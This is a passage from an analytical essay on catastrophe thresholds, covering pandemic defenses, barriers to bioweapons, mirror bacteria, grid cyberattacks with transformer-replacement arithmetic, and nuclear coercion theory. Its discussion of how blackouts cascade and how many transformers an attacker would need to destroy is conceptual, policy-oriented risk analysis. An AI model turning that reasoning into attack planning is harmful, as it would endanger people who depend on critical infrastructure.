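| 85% | almost nobody | 58% |
| 91% | almost nobody | almost nobody |

At an R0 of 10, a huge effort that blocks half of all transmission spares fewer than one person in a hundred from infection. Most of the benefit comes from the last few percentage points of the reduction needed to end the epidemic, as with the last stretch of a border wall. Unlike the wall, though, a defense against disease doesn't have to close every gap. At an R0 of 3, the epidemic will end even if a third of transmission continues.

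Public health services have contained contagious diseases without a vaccine. SARS, a relative of COVID-19 with an R0 of about 3, infected roughly 8,100 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 before isolation and quarantine ended the outbreak. Isolation worked because patients mostly spread the disease after they were obviously ill. COVID-19 often spread before patients felt ill, but China still suppressed it for more than two years, with severe disruption to daily life and the economy, until more contagious variants arrived and the government abandoned the effort in late 2022. Such measures have to be kept up, because most of the people they protect are still not immune when they end.

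If measures work independently, their effects multiply. Two measures that each block half of transmission together leave a quarter of it, which is enough to make an outbreak shrink if the R0 is 3. If the R0 is 10, it would take four such measures.

### Respirators

If everybody wears a good mask, the air an infected person breathes out passes through two masks before somebody else breathes it in. Each N95 respirator (FFP2 in Europe) cuts the dose about tenfold, so two cut it about a hundredfold. Sear (2024), in *Estimating the population-level effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, estimated that universal use of these respirators would cut the reproduction number of COVID-19 only about ninefold. The reduction is smaller because many infections happen during contacts so intense that a small fraction of the virus would still be enough.

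Sear fitted his model to seven million contacts recorded by Britain's COVID-19 app. He estimated that surgical masks would reduce transmission by about 60 per cent, just short of the reduction needed to contain a pathogen with an R0 of 3. He acknowledged that mask trials neither strongly support nor disprove these estimates.

If the ninefold estimate is right, universal use of respirators would end an epidemic with an R0 of 3. At an R0 of 10, it would leave the reproduction number at 1.1, and about 19 per cent of people would still catch the disease. But people take respirators off to eat and sleep. If more than a quarter of transmission would normally happen where nobody wears one, mainly at home, perfect use everywhere else would not end the epidemic even at an R0 of 3.

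Respirators may be more useful for keeping a country running during the epidemic. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) warns that so many people might stay away from work that vital industries would fail. It cites an analysis that found disposable N95s would not keep indoor workers safe from a disease as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. Those workers would need better protection, such as elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters.

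Reusable respirators cost $20 to $40 each, against about $1 for an N95, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. One can last a worker for thousands of shifts, and a stockpile takes up about 1.5 per cent of the warehouse space of the equivalent N95s. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) proposed that the US government start with 200,000 of them for about $10 million. At $30 each, one for every American would cost around $10 billion, less than one per cent of the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for Golden Dome. *The four pillars*, a more optimistic plan for countering catastrophic biological threats, argues that protecting essential workers early gives time to make more equipment and new medicines, and that widespread protection under three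 of its pillars might be feasible by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

### Cleaner indoor air

Cleaning the air in buildings requires much less effort from the people inside, and it can work before anyone knows an outbreak has started. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) compares the available methods by equivalent air changes per hour. Ten equivalent air changes per hour lower the amount of live pathogen in a room as much as replacing its air with clean air ten times an hour would.

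| Method | Equivalent air changes per hour | Cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-made box of filters and a fan | about 15 in a room 15 feet square | under $100, then $80 to $90 a year | noise |
| Upper-room ultraviolet | 24 against tuberculosis in hospital rooms | about $300 a year per unit, bought in bulk | needs a high ceiling |
| Far-ultraviolet | 35 to 184 in a test chamber | $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 1,000 square feet | cost and ozone |
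| Triethylene glycol vapour | 9 to 29 in tests | dispenser under $300, then $131 a year per 1,000 cubic feet | few tests on people |

Conventional germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers aim them above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light, at a wavelength of 222 nanometres, barely penetrates living skin and can shine on an occupied room. Lerner and colleagues think it is probably safe, but the only long-term study in humans followed six ophthalmologists for a year.

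Sear's model implies that doubling the supply of clean air cuts transmission by about 30 per cent, because the risk falls roughly with the square root of the dose. Cutting transmission by two thirds would take about nine times as much clean air, and cutting it by 90 per cent would take a hundred times as much. A classroom that now gets two air changes an hour would need 18 to bring an R0 of 3 down to 1, and 200 to do the same for an R0 of 10. Several methods can provide 18, but only far-ultraviolet light might provide 200. It came close in the test chamber, and an experiment in an occupied room produced an estimate of 2,960, assuming that the air mixed poorly. The lamps would not prevent infections in homes and buses that don't have them.

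The measured effects on real infections have been much smaller so far. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues switched ultraviolet air cleaners on and off in the shared areas of four Australian care homes for about two years. The rate of respiratory infections was 9 per cent lower with the devices on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later analysis of the trend over the whole study found 12 per cent fewer infections. A reduction of that size across a whole population would end an epidemic only if R0 were below about 1.14.

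Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, reported that infections needing hospital treatment were 88 per cent rarer in a Danish care home with far-ultraviolet lamps in its common rooms than in ten homes without them. A second home had lamps in the bedrooms as well, which should have made them at least as effective, but its reduction was only 31 per cent and not statistically significant. The researchers did not assign the homes at random, they counted urinary infections along with respiratory ones, and one of their listed affiliations is the company that makes the lamps. They call the results preliminary, and it would be unwise to rely on the 88 per cent figure.

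A British trial of portable air filters in 95 care homes found no benefit. But critics quoted in CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* said that a home counted as compliant if its filters ran as little as a fifth of the time, and that the units changed the air only once or twice an hour. The trial is therefore weak evidence against filters, though it suggests fairly strongly that people switch them off when they are noisy.

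None of these trials measured what would happen if most of a country's buildings had clean air. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* estimates that germicidal ultraviolet light in general could reduce airborne spread by 30 to 75 per cent, which would end an epidemic with an R0 below 1.4 at the low end of the range and below 4 at the high end. *The impact of far-UVC on pathogen reduction in healthcare facility built environments* (2026) reviewed 14 studies on hospitals and similar buildings, 12 of which measured only what happened to microbes after minutes or hours of exposure. Better evidence will take time. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) describes a research plan in which large randomised trials come last, after work on dosage and safety.

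### Early detection

Early detection lets other defenses begin sooner, though it doesn't block transmission by itself. Suppose a city of ten million notices an outbreak once 10,000 residents, or one in a thousand, have caught the disease. At the growth rate used above, the city would reach that point 20 days after its hundredth case and would reach ten million cases 30 days later. A monitoring system that raised the alarm at 100 cases would give the city 20 more days to respond, provided the government acted on the alarm.

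Outbreak detection is still poor. Mpox, Ebola, measles and other outbreaks in 2025 exposed persistent weaknesses in it, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). Detection is hardest, and would help most, with a disease that spreads before people feel ill, because hospitals see the first patients only after those patients have infected others. Sequencing genetic material from sewage or travellers' swabs could find such a disease earlier, but somebody has to pay for weekly sampling, even in years when it finds nothing.

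By the practical standard, a pathogen with an R0 of 3 and obvious symptoms probably falls short of an absolute threshold. A prepared world could block the required two thirds of transmission by combining isolation, respirators and cleaner air, and isolation alone can sometimes be enough, as it was with SARS. But stopping a deadly disease with an R0 of 10 that spread before symptoms would require blocking 90 per cent of transmission. No country could reliably do that next year, whatever it spent, though it might over twenty years, with clean air built into most buildings and a vaccine in 100 days.

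### Reasons to doubt that anyone could do it

So far we have assumed that somebody already has such a pathogen. The usual evidence that acquiring one is harder than it sounds is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that had a lot of money, trained scientists and a desire to kill large numbers of people. In the early 1990s it tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax as weapons, but it is not known to have killed anyone with either. Its attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

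Aum's failure is good evidence that money and scientific training are not enough. It is weaker evidence about pandemics, because neither botulism nor anthrax normally spreads between people. Aum needed large amounts of material to kill many people, but a group with a contagious pathogen would not.

The Soviet programme was far larger. After signing the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them for about two decades. The size of that workforce is a reason to doubt that a small group could do the same. But the programme included smallpox, which is both contagious and deadly, so it also shows that a determined state can acquire a pandemic weapon while denying that it has one. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. A smallpox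 leak might have kept spreading and killed more people.

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, explains why bioweapons development goes slowly even for states. Much of the knowledge in a laboratory is tacit. Staff learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. Experienced teams lose this knowledge when people leave or when managers keep departments apart for secrecy. A published paper is therefore much less useful to a newcomer than it seems.

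By contrast, Lerner and colleagues, citing the biologist Kevin Esvelt, write that research and cheaper tools could within years give tens of thousands of people the ability to create especially dangerous pathogens. Automation and commercial services can replace some skills that scientists once had to learn by hand, and researchers now run trials of how much AI helps novices. But a lack of tacit knowledge could still stop most of those people. The disagreement is about how quickly such knowledge will become unnecessary, and the history of programmes that ended decades ago cannot settle that.

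Biology may limit how destructive an engineered pathogen can be. A pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to spread, so natural selection often favours milder strains. This happened after Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits. At first the virus killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, but within a few years less deadly strains became the most common. Many biologists doubt that anyone could easily make a pathogen both much more contagious and much deadlier than what evolution has produced.

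Selection for milder strains offers little reassurance. After the myxoma virus was released in Australia, rabbit numbers fell by common estimates from 600 million to 100 million in about two years, before milder strains could help them much. Selection acts over many generations of a pathogen and need not protect the people who catch the early strains. A pathogen can also kill ten million people without exceeding natural limits, as COVID-19 did. The argument from natural limits is much stronger against claims about human extinction.

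A contagious disease can spread back to the attacker's own country, which makes it a poor weapon for a state that wants to win a war and harder to use for blackmail. The remaining risks are accidents and the kind of attacker Sotala had in mind, who does not care about surviving.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many molecules of life are chiral, meaning they have two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Such a bacterium could not evolve from existing life, but creating one will become increasingly feasible as science advances, according to the accompanying *Technical report on mirror bacteria*.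 The scientists thought this was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments.

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, as do many of the viruses that infect bacteria. Most antibiotics also work by fitting a target of a particular shape. The scientists therefore feared that mirror bacteria could evade much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants, and have few natural enemies to limit their numbers.

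If that is correct, mirror bacteria would come closer to a strictly absolute threshold than any virus. Defences against an epidemic work by blocking transmission between people, but a mirror bacterium might live in soil and water and infect people from there, so blocking all human contact would not stop it. Suitable antibiotics might save patients who received them in time, but nobody could treat a whole continent's wild animals and crops, and a faster vaccine programme would not solve that problem. Even so, calling the threshold "absolute in principle" would be too strong, because some people might survive in buildings with filtered air and stored food, and somebody might one day invent a virus that kills mirror bacteria.

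Scientists cannot directly test the warning about mirror bacteria without creating them. The evidence comes from individual mirror molecules, which enzymes generally fail to break down and which tend to provoke weak immune responses. These findings may not hold for a whole organism. Mirror bacteria might not find enough to eat, because many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness for them. They might survive on nutrients that have no handedness, but they would compete with microbes that can eat nearly everything. It is also unclear whether they would evade every part of an immune system or only some of it. Given these uncertainties, the case against creating them rests mostly on how bad and how permanent a mistake could be. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist and co-author of the warning, told AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, that an accidental escape could be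 "devastating for the entire world".

The responses have mostly supported the warning. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund such work. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Scientists have met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the risks, and in September 2026 the newsletter Pandora Report (2026) listed a conference on mirror life in Singapore.

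Participants at these meetings largely agree that nobody should make a living mirror microbe, but they disagree about the research that comes before it. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and they can't reproduce, so they pose no comparable danger. But some of the same work could bring a complete mirror cell closer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare for stronger action by governments. It also raises the possibility of regulating the key technologies that would make a mirror cell possible, but says this needs more discussion.

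## Attacks on critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems that other services cannot do without, especially power, water, communications and payments. An attacker who shuts one down harms everyone who depends on it without reaching each victim, as a contagious disease can. But an epidemic grows until something stops it, whereas engineers start repairing a failed power grid within minutes. An attack can therefore kill ten million people only if the service stays down longer than people can survive without it.

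The harm comes in four stages. The attacker gains access to a system, then disrupts the service. The disruption cascades through the rest of the system and then to whatever depends on it, so that water pumps stop, phone masts run out of battery and shops cannot take cards. Finally, the operators restore service by restarting the equipment that still works and replacing the rest.

Gaining access is a contest of skill, as in the earlier model of software flaws, and a better defender can win it. But once a large transformer has burned out, a replacement takes just as long to arrive whether a great power or a storm destroyed the old one.

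### The largest outages were accidents

| Event | Cause | Who or what it affected | How long it lasted | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Accident | 50 million people | a day or two in most places | under $10 billion |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Attack | 230,000 people | several hours | no established figure |
| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | Attack | part of Kyiv | about an hour | no established figure |
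| NotPetya, 2017 | Attack | companies in dozens of countries | days to weeks | about $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Accident | 8.5 million computers | hours to days | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Accident | 60 million people | 6 to 24 hours | €1.6 billion in Spain |

Russia's two attacks on the Ukrainian grid showed for the first time that a cyberattack could cut off a country's electricity, according to Auburn University's *Powering Through Requires Securing the Grid*. Both attacks were small, though, and after the one in 2015, Ukrainian crews restored power by driving to the substations and working the switches by hand.

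In 2017, Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, malicious software that wiped computers there and then spread around the world. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk took about ten days to reinstall its whole network. Its chairman said staff handled roughly 80 per cent of the usual volume manually in the meantime.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 did similar damage without an attacker. The security company sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time.

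The worst scares since the Iberian blackout have also looked like accidents. In November 2026, the United States had more than a week of failures, including a daylong Microsoft outage and a nationwide halt to flights. According to *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026), officials found no evidence that the failures were connected or malicious. POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025* covers 15 major events and lists no attacks among its cause categories.

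We can compare blackouts by multiplying the number of people by the time they spent without power. If the 2015 attack lasted six hours for everyone it affected, Ukrainians lost about 57,500 person-days of electricity. The Iberian blackout left 60 million people without power for about ten hours, a loss of 25 million person-days, more than 400 times as many. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimates that an attack would have to cut off power to about 100 million people for a week to do $100 billion of damage. That is 700 million person-days, 28 times the Iberian blackout and about 12,000 times the Ukrainian attack.

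### How a blackout spreads

In a cascading failure, each part that fails makes others more likely to fail. Power grids are prone to these failures because their equipment has to stay within narrow limits of voltage and frequency. A generator outside those limits disconnects to avoid damage, which can push the rest of the grid further out of range.

The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe to spread through rising voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Many generators in Spain had been helping to hold the voltage down. When some disconnected, the voltage rose, and more disconnected. The first of three large losses came at 12:32:57 and the other two about 20 seconds later. Together they totalled about 2,000 megawatts, equal to roughly 8 per cent of the Spanish demand that the blackout then cut off. By 12:33:21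 the peninsula had lost its main connections to France and Morocco, and the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal were collapsing.

Spain still had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to switch it on by hand, and nobody could have intervened in 24 seconds. Both countries' automatic defences cut off customers, but that could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage.

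Power returned quickly because disconnecting had protected most of the affected generators from damage. By seven the next morning, 99 per cent of Spanish demand was back. The safety devices that spread a blackout therefore also tend to keep it short. To cause a long blackout, an attacker has to keep triggering new failures while operators try to restart the grid, or destroy equipment, although that damage doesn't spread by itself the way disconnections do. GovAI examined both methods and found no single technical obstacle. It sees the main difficulty as having enough people and skills to coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

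### Deaths and the length of an outage

Short blackouts kill people, but not many. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 more deaths than expected in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300. Officials had counted seven deaths. Women over 84 accounted for most of the increase. Over the full week the excess was no longer clear, perhaps because some of the people who died were so frail that they would have died within days anyway. Portugal had no clear excess.

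The 2003 blackout caused about 90 excess deaths in New York City, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017 is the best modern example of a much longer outage. *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change* reports that residents went without power for 84 days on average and cites an estimate of 4,645 deaths from the hurricane and its aftermath. That estimate comes from a household survey with a very wide margin of error, and the government's official toll is 2,975. The table uses the higher figure.

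| Outage | Approximate length | Excess deaths per million people | Deaths at that rate in a country of 340 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 10 hours | 3.5 | 1,200 |
| New York City, 2003 | 1 to 2 days | 11 | 3,800 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 84 days | 1,400 | 480,000 |

The death toll in Puerto Rico was about 17 per million people per day. At that rate, a blackout of the entire United States would have to last nearly five years to kill ten million people. Duration therefore matters most, but an outage of a few months would kill that many only if conditions became far worse than in Puerto Rico.

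A long nationwide blackout might be deadlier than Puerto Rico's. Puerto Rico received food, fuel, generators and repair crews from the mainland, and a country that was dark from coast to coast would have much less help. In 2008 William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on electromagnetic attacks, told Congress that losing the infrastructure for a long time might leave only about a tenth of Americans alive. He reasoned from the small population the country supported before modern infrastructure. This is a weak basis for a forecast because it leaves out rationing, imports and repairs. But Puerto Rico's experience doesn't rule out a much higher toll, since no rich country as large as the United States has lost power for a year.

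The death rate needed to kill ten million people also depends on how many people the outage affects. It is 11 per cent if the outage affects 93 million people, 3 per cent if it affects 340 million, and 1 per cent if it affects a billion.

Whether the toll rose that far would probably depend on water, because people survive only a few days without it. Supplying three litres per person to a city of ten million takes 30,000 tonnes a day, or a thousand large tanker loads. A government could deliver that to one city while it had fuel and open roads, but could hardly supply twenty cities at once. Cutting off so many people by attacking water alone would be difficult, because the United States has tens of thousands of separate local water systems. A long power cut could stop most of them together once their backup generators ran out of fuel.

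Attacks on communications and payment systems kill less directly. A payment failure can stop food deliveries, but shops can accept cash or give credit, and a government can hand out food. Bank records survive if the banks have kept good backups. A communications failure does the most harm during a power cut, because the crews restoring power need to talk to one another.

### How long repairs take

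Large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and local networks, are the standard example of equipment that is hard to replace. The American grid has thousands of them, ageing and built by hand, and a blackout could last years if enough failed, according to a magazine article that Fitzgerald (2026) recommends in *What if America Went Completely Dark?*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack destroys 40 large transformers. The country has 10 spares, which crews install at once, and can obtain two replacements a month. It is then 30 short, and full repair takes 15 months. With 35 spares it would be five short, and repair would take two and a half months. In general, if the attack destroys *L* transformers, the country has *S* spares and *r* replacements arrive each month,

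months to full repair = (L − S) / r

Extra spares reduce the total shortage even more than they reduce the repair time, because fewer transformers are missing and each is missing for less time. If one transformer arrives every half month, the country with 10 spares loses about 233 transformer-months of service, compared with 7.5 for the country with 35 spares. The extra spares make the repair six times shorter and the total shortage 31 times smaller.

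If the victims can endure an incomplete grid for *M* months, the attack exceeds that limit once

L > S + rM

For a limit of six months, the attacker has to destroy more than 22 transformers if there are 10 spares, and more than 47 if there are 35. This threshold depends on spares and repair capacity, not military strength, because more troops would not make replacement transformers arrive sooner.

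Real grids can lose some transformers without a blackout, and operators can ration the remaining power so that hospitals and waterworks get it first. But many large transformers are custom-built, so a spare may not fit. Replacement could also slow if the factories or ports lost power.

Military strength can still affect how many transformers the attacker destroys, and it matters a great deal if the attacker strikes repeatedly. An enemy that destroys another two transformers every month cancels out the replacements, so the shortage never shrinks. The outcome then depends on whether the victims are strong enough, relative to the attacker, to stop the attacks.

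Ukraine has been in that kind of contest since Russia began bombarding its power system in 2022. Before the invasion, Ukraine had modernised its transmission network, stockpiled spare equipment and planned for likely emergencies. During the war, its crews have used satellite terminals when ordinary communications failed. Ukrainians have endured long power cuts in winter, but years of missile attacks by a much stronger enemy have not produced a permanent nationwide blackout. This is better evidence about recovery than any cyberattack has provided so far, though Ukraine also had air defences and extensive foreign help.

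### An estimate of a long regional blackout

*Business Blackout* (2015), a study by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, gives the best-known estimate of the cost of a longer blackout. In its scenario, an attack damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States and leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington without power. Half of the power is back in three days, but some areas wait up to two weeks, and repairs take a year. The economy loses $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. *Business Blackout* calls the scenario improbable but technologically possible, and presents it as a stress test for insurers.

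In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) finds these figures hard to believe. He points out that the 2003 blackout affected 50 million people and cost under $10 billion, so doubling the number of people should not multiply the cost by more than 24. He adds that no cyber incident has cost more than $40 billion.

Johansmeyer's comparison leaves out duration. If power returns steadily within each of the two periods, people in the Lloyd's scenario go without it for about five days on average, compared with about one day in 2003. Nearly twice as many people lose power for five times as long, which accounts for a ninefold difference in cost. Inflation and the damaged generators explain only part of the remaining difference. GovAI's estimate is about $143 per person-day, much closer to the 2003 figure of up to $200 than to the $520 or so that Lloyd's implies. Johansmeyer is probably right that Lloyd's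 overstated the cost, but by a factor of about two or three rather than 24.

On Lloyd's assumptions and at Puerto Rico's daily death rate, the scenario would kill about 8,000 people. That would make it one of the worst disasters in American history, but the toll would have to be more than a thousand times higher to reach the threshold of ten million deaths.

### Whether defenders can cover every weak point

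Pessimists argue that interconnection has created more single points of failure than defenders can protect. One company's mistake crashed millions of computers in 2024, and a deliberate attack through a similar supplier could be much more destructive. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, including that they need to succeed only once and can choose their targets and timing. It also reports the common view that the best attackers will get into any target if they have enough time. Large companies can pay for teams to watch their networks around the clock, but many small utilities cannot. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior American energy official, says that expanding the grid to supply AI is giving adversaries more to attack.

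Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, add that an autonomous program could copy itself and keep attacking without the fuel and ammunition that a physical weapon needs. If so, it might be able to disrupt repairs repeatedly, as a long outage requires. They acknowledge that there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed a fully autonomous weapon of this kind. They also set their threshold for a catastrophe far below ten million deaths, at about the level of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed around 230,000 people.

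The opposing argument is that defenders don't have to keep every attacker out, because they can repair flaws, disconnect the affected part of a network, run equipment by hand and restore data from backups. Lohn notes that backups and manual controls limit how much damage any cyberattack can do. The Ukrainian switches and Maersk's paperwork support him. So does Johansmeyer's search of a database of 873 state-linked cyber operations between 2005 and 2023, which found only eight that destroyed data or sabotaged equipment in the energy sector, none with a lasting effect on the power supply.

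The pessimists have the stronger case on access and disruption, since no defender can guarantee that an attacker will never cause an expensive failure somewhere. But killing ten million people would require the failure to last for months across a very large area, and whether that happens depends more on the ability to recover than on the number of ways in. The strongest objection is that operators may lose the ability to run systems by hand. Lohn warns that as companies automate, they may remove manual controls, or their staff may forget how to use them. The maximum damage from an attack would then rise even if weapons did not improve.

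### Proposals for resilience

Most proposals assume that some attacks will succeed and aim to make the resulting outages smaller or shorter. *Weathering the Storm* (2026), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, sets out how to divide the grid into "strategic power islands" that could separate from the rest in an emergency. This would limit how far a failure spreads, but an island with too few generators would have to cut off some customers.

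The laboratory's earlier study, *Surfing the Wave* (2025), recommends spreading generation and storage over many small sites, so that an attacker would have to disrupt many more targets to cause a blackout. Advanced batteries might also eventually help restart the grid. The study cautions that decentralisation has limits. Many small devices help little if one supplier's software controls them all, because a single fault can then stop them together, as happened to many Windows computers in 2024.

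Dubber and Lazar want governments to invest in backups that work without computers. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* recommends an operations centre with clearer authority, because American agencies have coordinated poorly even in smaller incidents.

Stockpiling spare equipment is the simplest proposal and probably one of the best. If a large transformer costs $10 million, the 25 extra spares in the worked example cost $250 million, or 0.25% of the damage in GovAI's $100 billion scenario. The spares are just as useful after a storm. But a utility has to pay for them now and may never need them, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

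### How close infrastructure damage comes to the threshold

Even huge data losses fall far short of an absolute threshold, because a victim with good offline backups can restore most of the data, and almost any country could have such backups within a year or two. A cascading blackout is harder to rule out. Spain and Portugal could not stop theirs once it had begun, and a defender may be unable to prevent every such collapse at any feasible cost. But a blackout that leaves equipment intact ends within days unless the attacker can keep causing new ones.

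Destroying grid equipment across most of a continent comes closest to an absolute threshold. If replacements take years and the victims have few spares, no amount of money would restore the grid in the first year, and the outage could also cut off water, fuel and food. The threshold could be absolute in practice over that year, but not over ten years, because the victims could have bought spares, kept manual controls and stored enough fuel to run the waterworks.

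It is far from clear that anyone could cross that threshold by cyberattack. The attacker would have to do lasting damage at a great many sites almost at once, and no recorded attack has come close. GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out the $100 billion attack it describes, but that possible retaliation or escalation would strongly discourage them outside an active conflict. A week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would still kill far fewer than ten million. A state with a large missile force could destroy more equipment than a hacker could and keep striking the repairs, as Russia has tried to do in Ukraine, but its victims could retaliate with force.

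## From the power to destroy to leverage

An attacker that can kill millions of people has to turn that power into leverage to gain land, money or safety, because the killing itself provides none of them. Leverage is the ability to change what others do by threatening to harm them. Schelling contrasted this with brute force. An army uses brute force when it drives the inhabitants out of a valley, and it succeeds if it is stronger than whoever resists. If it instead burns one village so that the others will pay tribute, it relies on its power to hurt. That power works through what the villagers want and fear, and it works best if the army never has to burn a second village.

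Schelling illustrated the difference with the career of Genghis Khan. At first the Mongols killed the people they defeated, because dead enemies could not threaten them later. Then the Khan discovered that he could make captive women, children and old men walk ahead of his army, so that a town that resisted would kill them first. Schelling similarly saw the political target of the Hiroshima bombing as the survivors in Tokyo, rather than the dead or the factories they had worked in.

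The power to hurt can achieve things that force cannot. A policeman can knock a man out, but he then has to carry him to jail. If he instead twists the man's arm and eases off whenever the man walks, the man will walk there himself. But the power to hurt cannot physically stop anybody. Schelling pointed out that a hundred million Soviet deaths would not have halted a Soviet attack already under way. A state that relies on retaliation is protected only while its enemy believes the retaliation would come.

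### What a threat needs

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, described coercion as a simple game in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he had given in 1959. The victim complies or resists, and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes the victim. Once the victim has resisted, punishment gains the threatener nothing and usually does the threatener some harm, so a sensible victim will notice that the threatener has little reason to carry it out.

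The target first has to know about the threat. A government that hides a new weapon so that nobody can prepare against it gets no leverage from the weapon while it stays hidden.

The victim also has to believe the threat. Ellsberg listed four ways to make it plausible that the threatener would carry out a punishment that also hurts itself. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, or stake something it would lose by backing down, such as its reputation. It can leave the victim unsure what the rational response would be. Or it can appear irrational, which is easiest for someone who really is, as in Ellsberg's example of Hitler.

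The target must also expect to be spared if it complies, as Schelling insisted. He said he sometimes kept his own children in order with vague warnings about his anger, until one of them told another that "Daddy's mad already", which ruined the threat.

Lastly, the target must be unable to remove the threat by striking first. This depends partly on how well the threatener's weapons would survive, and partly on how badly the target wants to try. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out when a government would prefer to attack. Give each outcome a value, and the government should strike first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is higher than

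(peace − striking first) / (peace − being struck first)

He called this the "critical risk". If peace is worth 100, striking first 60 and being struck first 0, the critical risk is 40 per cent. If the enemy's weapons become so exposed that striking first is worth 90, the critical risk falls to 10 per cent. This quantifies Wohlstetter's warning that exposed weapons can invite an attack, especially if their owner seems likely to attack anyway.

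Ellsberg's own example was a proposal to put slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would hardly have reduced what the Soviet Union could gain by attacking first, because a surprise attack would have destroyed most of them. But they would have made an American first strike more effective. Each side would then have had more reason both to attack and to fear attack, so the missiles could have made the United States less safe.

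### A small chance of an enormous loss

Suppose a nuclear state demands a province and threatens an attack that would kill ten million people. The government that owns the province would accept 50,000 deaths in a war to keep it. Let *C* be the cost of the concession, *L* the loss if the threatener attacks, and *p* the probability that it attacks after a refusal. A government that only wants to minimise its expected losses should give way if

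C < pL

With these numbers, the government should give way once *p* exceeds 0.5 per cent, so the threatener does not have to seem likely to attack. Even if the government thinks the threatener would back down 99 times out of a hundred, refusing means 100,000 expected deaths, twice what the province is worth.

The assurance matters just as much as the threat. If *r* is the probability of an attack after the government has complied, the condition becomes

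C < (p − r)L

When *p* is 2 per cent, giving up the province reduces expected deaths by 200,000 if *r* is zero, but by only 20,000 if *r* is 1.8 per cent. In the second case the government should keep the province, even though it believes the threat just as much.

As *L* grows, the probability needed to justify compliance shrinks. A threat to kill all eight billion people would justify giving up the province at a probability of one in 160,000. Taken literally, this means that a government would have to give up a province to anyone who made this threat, unless it could dismiss the threat with near certainty. Governments do not behave this way, and they have good reasons not to.

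The target may be able to use the same argument. Suppose it also has nuclear weapons, and a war would kill ten million people on each side. If the threatener values the province at only 10,000 deaths, it should drop its demand once the risk of war exceeds 0.1 per cent. Both sides now have a reason to give way, so the size of the possible loss no longer determines which one does. That depends on resolve, the willingness to risk war for the thing in dispute. If the crisis drags on and the shared risk slowly rises, the threatener reaches its limit of 0.1 per cent well before the target reaches its limit of 0.5 per cent.

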